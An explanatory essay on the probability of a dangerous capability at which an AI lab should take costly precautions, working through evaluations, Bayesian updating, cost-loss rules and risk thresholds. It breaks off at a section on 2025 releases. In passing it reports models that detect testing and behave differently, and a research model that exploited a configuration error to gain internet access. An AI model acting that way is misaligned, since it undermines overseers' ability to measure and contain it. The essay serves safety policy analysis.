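# What probability of a dangerous capability should trigger costly precautions at an AI lab

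## Dangerous capabilities, tests and precautions

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid. Often the results don't establish whether a model is dangerous. The company would like to release the finished model, but the safeguards needed if it is dangerous would require a lot of money or time, or make the model much less useful. Someone has to decide whether the probability of danger is high enough to justify those safeguards.

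A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could cause or enable catastrophic harm if nothing prevented it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies. The dangers they most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. Nine of the twelve policies set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards.

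In biology, the worry is mostly that models will help novices. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from the company that makes the Claude models, sets one threshold at models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. A model crosses a second threshold, for new kinds of weapon, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

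OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the company's definition of "Critical", its highest level of cyberattack capability. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only the goal.

Unlike the other dangerous capabilities, automated AI research would not kill anyone directly, but it could cause all the others to arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

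### What a capability evaluation measures

A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model has a dangerous capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. The developer picks tasks that represent the capability, decides what score corresponds to the capability threshold, and runs the model on the tasks. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer can make an "inability" argument that the model cannot do the harm and so needs no safeguards against it.

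The strength of that argument depends on the tasks. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky describes the ideal experiment. Researchers would recruit determined people with no relevant expertise, give one group the model and the other only textbooks and search engines, tell both to build and release a weapon, and count how many succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it in a laboratory with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties. Such trials are slow and expensive, and when Karnofsky wrote, most evaluations were much simpler, for instance sets of questions about chemistry and biology.

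Failing an easy test of this sort is evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability, but passing one says little about whether the model has it, just as passing first-year chemistry doesn't show that a student could run a chemical weapons program. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that as models improved, easy evaluations would stop providing either reassurance or clear signs of danger. He proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still lack the real capability, but no practical test would be left to show this, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

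### Why a test gives a probability

The first source of doubt is the use of safe stand-in tasks in place of dangerous ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), comprehensive studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare and expensive, and law and ethics limit what they can include. The report finds it unclear whether existing evaluations overstate or understate the risk. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that researchers check how well a stand-in predicts results on similar tasks before they extrapolate to dissimilar ones. Its example of strong predictive performance is an R² above 0.25, which can leave nearly three quarters of the variation in outcomes unexplained even on similar tasks.

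Testers may also fail to draw out what a model can do. The same model can fail with one prompt and succeed with another, or succeed once it has better tools or some extra training. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) includes an admission from 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. In its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

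Testing is harder for outsiders, who often get limited access to the model, little information about it and little time, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports. Some models also now detect that they are being tested and behave differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 conference participants helped to shape, lists this among the reasons to distrust test results, and concludes overall that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Tests can also overstate capability, because a model may pass by having memorized similar problems in training and would fail on new ones.

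Then there is sample size. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that still fits such a run reasonably well, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model fails all *n* independent trials of a task, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. Twenty failures in 20 trials give an upper bound of about 15 percent (14 percent by the exact formula), and 100 failures in 100 trials give about 3 percent. A developer who wants an upper bound below 1 percent needs 300 trials with no successes.

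Even a 3 percent success rate gives someone who makes 100 attempts about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The rule for bounding the success rate after repeated failures can also overstate what a test shows, because it assumes that the attempts are independent, and a hundred rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial. The rule accounts only for chance, so 3,000 failures on the wrong task, or with a poor prompt, give a very tight bound on an irrelevant rate.

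### From a result to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what a test result is worth. Take a model that experts think has a 10 percent chance of possessing some dangerous capability. Suppose the test flags 80 percent of models that have the capability and wrongly flags 10 percent of those that lack it. (These figures are illustrative.)

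Imagine 1,000 such models. One hundred have the capability, and the test flags 80 of them and misses 20. Of the 900 that lack it, the test flags 90 and clears 810. So 830 models get a clean result, and 20 of those are dangerous, which is 2.4 percent. Another 170 get a positive result, and 80 of those are dangerous, or 47 percent. In symbols, for the clean result:

P(capable | clean) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.024

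Neither answer is a verdict. The clean result cuts the probability to about a quarter of what it was, and the positive one leaves it slightly more likely than not that the alarm is mistaken. Both depend heavily on the starting estimate:

| Probability before the test | After a clean result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 30% | 9% | 77% |
| 50% | 18% | 89% |

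The probability after a test also depends on the test's quality. If poor prompting means the test flags only half of the capable models, a clean result lowers a 10 percent probability only to almost 6 percent. A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two clean results from such tests, each able to flag 80 percent of capable models, would lower 10 percent to about 0.5 percent. The errors usually won't be fully independent, since the same team with the same blind spots tends to run both tests. Worse, nobody can measure the 80 percent directly without a set of models known to have the capability, and no such set exists for a capability that no model has yet shown.

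People discussing such results mix up three numbers. The first is the score, say 85 percent of questions right on a virology quiz. The second is the probability that the capability is present, which was 2.4 or 47 percent in the example. The third is the probability that harm follows if the capability is present, which depends on who gets access, what they want, what else they need, and how well everyone else defends themselves. Karnofsky suggests that early incidents of AI-assisted fraud, for instance, might push banks to improve their detection before losses grow very large.

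If that last probability were 1 percent over a year without safeguards, the model with the clean test would carry a risk of about 1 in 4,000, and the one with the positive test about 1 in 200. Either model could score 85 percent on a quiz. A *risk threshold* sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold concerns only what the model can do. A company can cross one without crossing the other.

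### Who has to prove what

Most company policies connect tests to safeguards through what Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer calls *if-then commitments*. If a model has capability X, then precautions Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the capability next year and people who never expect it can sign the same commitment. The second group expects it to require little of them beyond the testing.

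An if-then commitment is worded as though somebody will know whether the model has capability X, but tests give only a probability. Policies deal with this in two ways. Under a *rule-out standard*, precautions apply unless the developer can show that the capability is absent. For example, the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic applied extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that year under this standard. Under a *rule-in standard*, precautions apply only once someone has shown that the capability is present. Shah and colleagues come close to this standard when they write that Google DeepMind will "only introduce mitigations if we identify such capabilities", although they also want mitigations prepared in advance on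 the basis of forecasts.

Each standard implies a *trigger probability*, the probability of a dangerous capability above which the developer takes a given precaution, even if the policy never states that number. In the worked example, the probability is 47 percent after a positive result and 2.4 percent after a clean one. A rule-in standard that demands "more likely than not" would not require safeguards even after the positive result, while a strict rule-out standard might require them even after the clean one. The standards also create different incentives for testing. A weak test finds nothing, which saves the developer money under a rule-in standard. Under a rule-out standard, that result isn't enough evidence to skip the precaution, so the developer has a reason to pay for a better test.

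A rule-out standard leads to more *false alarms*, cases in which a company takes precautions and the danger proves absent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, following an earlier international report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may turn out to be unnecessary or useless, but waiting for clear evidence can mean neglecting some risks altogether. A partial solution is an *alert threshold*, a test result set below the capability threshold so that work on safeguards starts early. It is hard to know how far below to set it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that its techniques could not confidently predict this margin, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

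### The range of precautions

A *precaution* is any step that lowers the risk, and the word covers measures with wildly different price tags. Roughly in order, from cheap and easy to undo to expensive:

1. More testing, and closer monitoring of how people use the model. A company can stop either one whenever it likes. Monitoring is not always cheap, though. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new system at about 20 percent.
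2. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and adding filters that block them. Legitimate users pay when a filter stops them by mistake. Determined users often get through anyway: one competition produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.
3. Restricting the model, or its riskier abilities, to vetted users. The company gives up customers but can widen access later.
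4. Protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can strip out the refusals. Strong protection takes long preparation, so a company that starts only after an alarming test result has started late.
5. Delaying a release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back several models, among them GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.
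6. Pausing training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, EconoTimes also reports. The cause was an incident and not a capability evaluation: a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

A company can end a delay or pause at any time, but it cannot take back model weights once it has published them for anyone to download. The benefit of a delay is limited, though, because openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months and lack effective safeguards against misuse.

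Karnofsky leaves quick, cheap measures out of if-then commitments because he thinks a developer can adopt them as soon as a risk seems "even somewhat plausible". He argues that expensive measures should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the benefits people lose while a useful model is withheld.

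## The expected-cost rule for acting on a small probability

Karnofsky's condition that expensive measures should prevent more expected damage than they cost has long been used in weather forecasting. When ice is possible, a road authority can either pay for gritting that may prove unnecessary or risk accidents. *Predictability and economic value*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces the *cost-loss model* of such choices to work by Ångström in 1922. The American meteorologist Allan Murphy developed the model in the 1960s and 1970s, and forecasters still use it to work out how much a forecast is worth to its users.

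In the simplest version, acting costs C and gives full protection. Doing nothing is free unless the event happens, and then the loss is L. If the event has probability *p*, doing nothing costs *p*L on average, so acting is cheaper when

*p* × L > C, or *p* > C / L

Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, which is worth taking whenever the forecast probability is above 10 percent. A business that can avoid $1 million of disruption from snow by spending $4,000 on overtime should act at any probability above 0.4 percent. At exactly 0.4 percent, it would waste the overtime on 249 nights out of 250 and still break even. A high rate of false alarms is therefore not evidence that the trigger is too low.

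### Adapting the rule to AI

An AI model can have a dangerous capability without anyone using it to cause a catastrophe, and most safeguards stop only part of the harm. The rule therefore needs two more quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability.
- *q* is the probability of a catastrophe if the model has the capability and nothing guards it.
- *e* is the share of the expected harm that the precaution prevents.
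- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the precaution.

Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pq*L. With it, the expected total is C plus the harm that still gets through, (1 − *e*)*pq*L. The precaution is worth taking when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

*p* × *e* × *q* × L > C

Dividing through gives the trigger probability:

*p*\* = C / (*e* × *q* × L)

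Suppose, for illustration, that restricting a model to vetted users for a year would cost $200 million, counting the company's lost revenue and the benefits other people would miss. The restriction would prevent 70 percent of the harm. If the model has the capability and anyone can use it, there is a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that year, and the catastrophe would cost $500 billion. Then *e* × *q* × *L* is 0.7 × 0.02 × $500 billion, or $7 billion, and the trigger probability is $200 million divided by $7 billion, or about 2.9 percent.

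| Assumptions | Trigger probability |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.9% |
| *q* is 0.2% instead of 2% | 29% |
| C is $2 billion instead of $200 million | 29% |
| Both changes together | Never worthwhile |
| The decision-maker bears only 5% of the loss | 57% |

With both changes, the precaution costs $2 billion and would prevent only $700 million of expected harm even if the model certainly had the capability.

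If C is the cost of a year's restriction, *q* has to be the chance of catastrophe in that same year. *q* should include only the risk that the model adds, since some people would attempt attacks without it.

### Who pays for the catastrophe

A company that restricts its model pays much of the cost itself, but most of the loss from an epidemic or a failed power grid would fall on people who have never dealt with it. If the company would bear 5 percent of the loss, its expected saving from the precaution is a twentieth of society's, so its trigger probability is 20 times as high, at about 57 percent. If a model has a 47 percent chance of having the capability after a positive test result, a $200 million precaution would prevent about $3.3 billion of expected harm to society. The company would save only about $165 million, so it would be better off releasing the model without the restriction.

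The 5 percent is invented, but there is little doubt about the direction of the gap. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so a company worth $25 billion that caused $500 billion of damage would pay at most 5 percent of it, even if every victim sued and won. The gap narrows if others bear part of the cost of the restriction. A company that would bear half of that cost, with users bearing the rest, would act at a probability of 29 percent.

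*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found the same mismatch when it asked 272 experts who was exposed to AI risks and who was responsible for addressing them. On most risks, the experts rated users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable. They gave developers of general-purpose AI lower vulnerability scores and some of the highest responsibility scores. The paper describes this as moral hazard, since a developer that slows down for safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Liability, compulsory insurance and regulation could each move some of the loss back onto the developer, which would raise the 5 percent in the formula.

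### Why one number cannot serve every precaution

The trigger probability depends on the particular precaution's cost and effectiveness, and on which precautions are already in place. No single probability of danger therefore justifies "precautions" in general. Suppose that *q* × L is still $10 billion, and that the $200 million package consists of filters, which cost $50 million and prevent 40 percent of the harm alone, and user vetting, which costs $150 million and raises the total to 70 percent. A delay would cost another $800 million and raise the total to 80 percent.

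| Step added | Extra cost | Extra share of harm prevented | Trigger probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | $50 million | 40% | 1.25% |
| Vetting of users | $150 million | 30% | 5% |
| Delay | $800 million | 10% | 80% |

The whole package beats doing nothing at any probability above 2.9 percent. But between 2.9 and 5 percent the company does better still with filters alone, because the filters are the cheapest part of the package and provide most of its benefit. A company that sets the trigger for an expensive measure by comparing it with no measures at all will adopt that measure at too low a probability. The reverse mistake is to reject all precautions at 4 percent because a delay would be unjustified at that probability.

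For the same reason, a probability is more useful than a bare statement that a model is or isn't dangerous. Roulston and Smith (2004) point out that forecasters who issue yes-or-no warnings are making hidden assumptions about the costs and losses of the people they warn. They also give a reason to set a trigger higher than C/L. People stop complying after too many false alarms, so fewer and better-founded warnings can prevent more damage. This matters for AI precautions that need other people's cooperation, such as a company asking hospitals to prepare for an attack. A filter on the company's own servers keeps working regardless of past false alarms, though managers may tire of paying for it.

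### What another test is worth

A company can often put off an expensive decision until it has run another test. The rule shows how much the test is worth. Take a model with a 10 percent chance of having the capability, and return to the $200 million restriction as a single package:

- Doing nothing has an expected cost of $1 billion.
- Restricting access at once has an expected cost of $500 million, made up of $200 million for the restriction and $300 million for the harm that gets through.
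- A perfect test would bring the expected cost down to $320 million, because the company would pay for the restriction only one time in ten.
- The imperfect test from the earlier example of 1,000 models would bring it down only to $474 million.

The imperfect test is therefore worth $26 million, and if it costs more than that, the company should skip it and restrict access. Its value is low because a clean result still leaves a probability of 2.4 percent, just below the 2.9 percent trigger. If the restriction cost $2 billion, the same test would be worth $220 million, because it could prevent a much larger mistake.

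Waiting is most valuable when the precaution can't be undone. Suppose the $2 billion has to be spent all at once, for instance on rebuilding the company's security, and the probability is 35 percent. That is above the 29 percent trigger, so spending now has a lower expected cost ($3.05 billion) than never spending ($3.5 billion). But running the imperfect test for a month, and spending only if the result is positive, lowers the expected cost to about $2.4 billion, including the extra harm that might happen during the unguarded month.

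Cheap, temporary steps can reduce the risk during that month. If the company could restrict access for the month at a cost of $20 million, it would prevent about $200 million of expected harm, and doing so would be worthwhile at any probability above about 3.4 percent. A company can therefore have good reason to restrict access immediately at 5 or 10 percent and still hold off on the $2 billion commitment at 35 percent. When the decision is whether to publish a model's weights, the possibility of learning more instead favors precaution, because it is a reason to delay publication.

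### Estimates of the harm

Applying the rule requires at least rough estimates of *q* and L. Most of the work on estimating them for AI concerns epidemics. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, describes it as the largest of its kind. Participants estimated the probability that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates, assuming that AI had reached one or another of 13 levels of ability, and assuming that certain safeguards were in place.

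The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25 percent. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

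In the influenza scenario, the capability adds 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk, which is an estimate of *q*. The safeguards remove 0.85 points of that, so *e* is about 0.9. But no AI company could achieve that figure alone, because part of the reduction comes from a law about DNA sales. The 1.5 percent estimate is conditional on a test score, so the experts had already made some allowance for the possibility that a model could score well on the test and still be little help in a laboratory. Multiplying it by a separate estimate of *p* would discount for that possibility twice.

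Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates expected deaths from attacks by individuals or very small groups. The model multiplies the number of people at each level of scientific training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being caught, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the virus would take off, and the number of deaths if it did. Suppose AI enabled an extra 10 percent of people with science degrees to make something like influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic from this source would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, and that expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year, which he values at about $100 billion. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate of the increase was about half that.

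These figures make the $10 billion used above for *q* × L look low. With Righetti's $100 billion, the trigger probability for the $200 million restriction falls to about 0.3 percent, so the rule would require the restriction even for a model that had passed its test and had only a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous. On those numbers, the expected-cost rule gives much the same answer as a strict rule-out standard. But Righetti's 90 percent range for annual deaths with such AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250.

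New evidence can change such estimates. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, with or without help from AI models available in mid-2025. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the three core tasks, against about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 forecasters had predicted before the results were known. Their median prediction for the AI group was 27 percent, and the virologists predicted 40 percent. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that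 AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the forecasters' revisions show how much a laboratory result can change *q*.

The loss from cyberattacks is easier to estimate because attacks are frequent. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the harm when it does, then compare the totals with and without AI. A further multiplier reflects how the company releases the model, since published weights expose more people than access through the company's servers. They chose most of the AI-related inputs themselves, for illustration. When they tried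 the same method on biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical threshold.

Saeri and colleagues asked experts a broader question, about any catastrophe with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. The experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause one by 2030 if nobody took further measures, and a 12 percent chance with practical, cost-effective measures. Neither figure can serve as *q* for a particular model, since both cover the whole industry over five years, but they suggest that the experts expect such measures to remove a bit less than half the risk.

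### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

A company could avoid having to put a price on the catastrophe by deciding in advance how much risk it will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that aviation and nuclear power do this. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, AI companies had capability thresholds but no clear risk thresholds, so nobody could tell whether the capability thresholds kept risk acceptably low.

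Under one proposal, the company first sets a risk threshold. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm and finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company works out which safeguards would bring the risk back below the risk threshold. Its everyday decisions can then rest mainly on capability evaluations, which are more reliable than estimates of risk.

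Suppose a regulator allows AI to add at most 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500, to the annual chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Williams and colleagues' experts gave a median forecast that a model that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza would add 0.95 points without safeguards and 0.1 points with the safeguards. That ability is therefore past the capability threshold, and those safeguards would be enough. If the probability that the company's model has the ability is *p*, releasing it without safeguards adds a risk of *p* × 0.95 points, which reaches the limit when *p* is about 21 percent. Under a risk threshold R, the trigger probability is R/*q*, where *q* is the risk an unguarded model adds if it has the ability, and it doesn't depend on the cost of the precaution.

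Cost matters again when someone has to choose R. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had copied their limits from other industries. Under those limits, the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Even the loosest limit is a thousand times stricter than the 0.1 percentage points of risk that remain after safeguards in the experts' forecast, and that forecast is for an event at least 100 times as deadly. The comparison is rough, since industrial limits often apply to one site or activity, but a regulator who copied them would probably have to forbid any model with this ability. The alternative is to weigh costs and benefits directly, which Koessler and colleagues think may be necessary for AI because its benefits could be so unusual.

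They advise against basing decisions on risk thresholds alone while the estimates are so poor, and other experts seem to share this caution. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2. The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (1.22), but their average rating was zero on whether crossing a threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release.

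Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, are less cautious. They want each capability threshold paired with a measurable standard for the safeguards, such as how often containment succeeds. They think regulators should set a risk limit through a democratic process. That limit and the level of capability determine how strong the safeguards must be, and if the developer can't meet that requirement, development stops. For cyberattacks, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of the steps in an attack so that evidence about one step updates the rest.

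Practice has moved more slowly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework a score of zero percent on whether it states its risk tolerance in fully quantitative terms. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but attaches no probability to it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), thresholds across the field were still mostly defined qualitatively or by capabilities as of September 2026.

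### The inputs are guesses

The most common complaint about the expected-cost rule is that nobody knows *q* or L, so its precise-looking answer is worthless. The disagreements are large. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares two sets of forecasts of how much future technology will add to a person's annual risk of dying in an engineered pandemic. The figure is 0.0021 percent using superforecasters' estimates and 0.0385 percent using domain experts', about 18 times as high. The middle half of the estimates from Parry and colleagues' forecasters ran from 0.005 to 1 percent.

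However, a company that refuses to estimate these quantities still makes an implicit guess. If it releases a model that has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous without taking a $200 million precaution, it is acting as if *e* × *q* × L were below $2 billion. Writing the number down lets other people challenge it. Many decisions are also the same across the whole range of plausible guesses. If plausible inputs put the trigger anywhere between 0.3 and 30 percent, a model with a 47 percent chance of being dangerous needs the precaution and one with a 0.1 percent chance doesn't. Better estimates are needed only for models that fall within that range.

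The rule uses the average of *q*, but surveys usually report the median, and the two can differ greatly when uncertainty is wide. If *q* is equally likely to be 0.02, 0.2 or 2 percent, the median is 0.2 percent and the average is 0.74 percent. Someone who used the median would set the trigger almost four times too high. Wide uncertainty is often a reason to act sooner, because the high estimates pull up the average.

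Dishonest estimates of *q* are a bigger worry than inaccurate ones. A company that wants to release a model can usually find a defensible value that permits it. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey agreed strongly that companies might play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44). Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each judge one step of an attack, so that no assessor controls the final figure. Without such checks, the rule can help an honest company think through its decision but does little to help outsiders hold a company to account.

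### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If L is large enough, the rule appears to require any precaution at any probability. If the loss from human extinction is set at $80 quadrillion ($10 million for each of 8 billion people) and the other figures stay the same, the trigger probability for the $200 million restriction falls to less than 1 in 5 million. No test could show that a model's risk was lower than that, so test results would no longer affect the decision. Philosophers call the general problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to hand over a wallet by promising an astronomically large reward.

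Part of the reply is that taking a precaution can also risk a vast loss. A pause that let a less careful developer take the lead might raise the chance of extinction, and withholding a model might delay a cure for something terrible. Once the sum includes the risks on both sides, the size of L matters less than whether the precaution lowers the total probability of disaster. A decision-maker can also refuse to count any *q* that lacks a worked-out route to harm of the sort Righetti supplies. This rule of thumb has no deep justification and could miss a danger that nobody has thought of.

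The more practical reply is that the estimates for epidemics aren't tiny. A 10 percent chance of a capability that adds 1 percentage point to the annual risk comes to 1 in 1,000 a year, a level of risk people routinely insure against. At such odds, the rule is more likely to lead to too little precaution than too much. The notes for the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn that a small chance of catastrophe may fall below the cost-loss ratio even though the event would ruin the client. The simple rule treats a loss of $500 billion as exactly 500 times as bad as a loss of $1 billion. If the larger loss is worse than that because a society can't recover from it, L should be higher than the dollar value of the damage, and the trigger should be lower.

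### Rivals may release it anyway

A precaution prevents less harm if attackers can use another company's model instead. If 80 percent of the harm would happen anyway, *e* falls from 0.7 to 0.14 and the trigger for the restriction rises from 2.9 percent to about 14 percent. This reasoning is sound within limits, and Anthropic's 2026 policy relies on a version of it.

But it matters whether the rival has already released its model or only might. If an equally capable and unguarded model will arrive in six months, the restriction helps for only half the year. The company can lift the restriction when the rival's model arrives, though, so the cost also halves and the trigger stays at 2.9 percent. A rival's expected release is therefore an argument against precautions with a large up-front cost, but it has little bearing on precautions a company can drop.

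The argument also leads to a bad result when several companies use it about each other. Suppose two companies have similar models with a 10 percent chance of a dangerous capability, and each can take the $200 million precaution. If only one does, attackers switch to the other model, and the precaution prevents $140 million of expected harm, less than it costs. If both do, they prevent $700 million of expected harm for $400 million. Each company correctly concludes that acting alone isn't worthwhile, so neither acts, and they forgo a net benefit of $300 million.

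Two companies that cared about the whole loss could solve this with a conditional promise, because once one has acted, the other's precaution prevents a further $560 million in losses. If each bore only 5 percent of the loss, they would need liability or regulation, because the second company would have to spend $200 million to save itself $28 million. Anterola and colleagues argue for minimum thresholds that apply to every company and that outsiders can check, which would remove the pressure to match the least careful competitor.

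Koessler and colleagues foresaw that companies might each behave recklessly because they expected the others to, and concluded that any risk threshold must state its baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different baselines, measuring added risk against a world without AI, their own previous model or competitors' models. The paper also describes how total risk can climb a long way without any single release looking serious if each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last. Measuring every model against one fixed baseline would prevent this.

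### Limits whatever the benefit

The expected-cost rule would allow a company to expose millions of people to a serious risk if the profits and other benefits were large enough. Many people think this is wrong, particularly when those exposed haven't agreed to the risk and get few of the benefits. Other industries don't permit it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) looks at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, which all combine estimates of probability with firm requirements that rule out certain events.

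Fixed risk limits and the expected-cost rule are easier to combine than the objection suggests. British nuclear regulation, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In many industries with two such limits, the operator must reduce any risk between them until the cost of further reductions would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Costs and benefits therefore determine what the operator must do only between the limits, and the comparison is weighted toward safety. If "grossly disproportionate" meant three times the benefit, the probability that triggers the $200 million restriction would fall from 2.9 percent to about 1 percent. Critics say the phrase is vague and can stifle innovation, but the experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey favored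 this approach for AI, giving each of its parts an average rating of about 0.9 or higher.

An absolute limit is harder to enforce for AI than for a reactor. Engineers can often show from a reactor's design that a certain failure can't happen. Touzet and colleagues point out that nobody can yet do this for large AI models, because their inner workings are trained rather than designed, and they call for research into systems that developers could prove safe. Until then, a regulator can apply a limit only to an estimated probability, which is open to all the doubts about guesswork. But a limit requires fewer guesses than the expected-cost rule, since the regulator can check a model against it using only *p*, *q* and *e*, without putting a price on the catastrophe.

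## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, 2025: safeguards without proof

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with costly new safeguards against biological weapons, and each admitted that it didn't know whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. On May 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model and the first it released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of filters and security measures. On July 17 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology, the level at which the company's policy requires safeguards before release.

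Each company feared that a novice could use its model to make a known biological weapon, but their policies and evidence differed.

### What the two policies required

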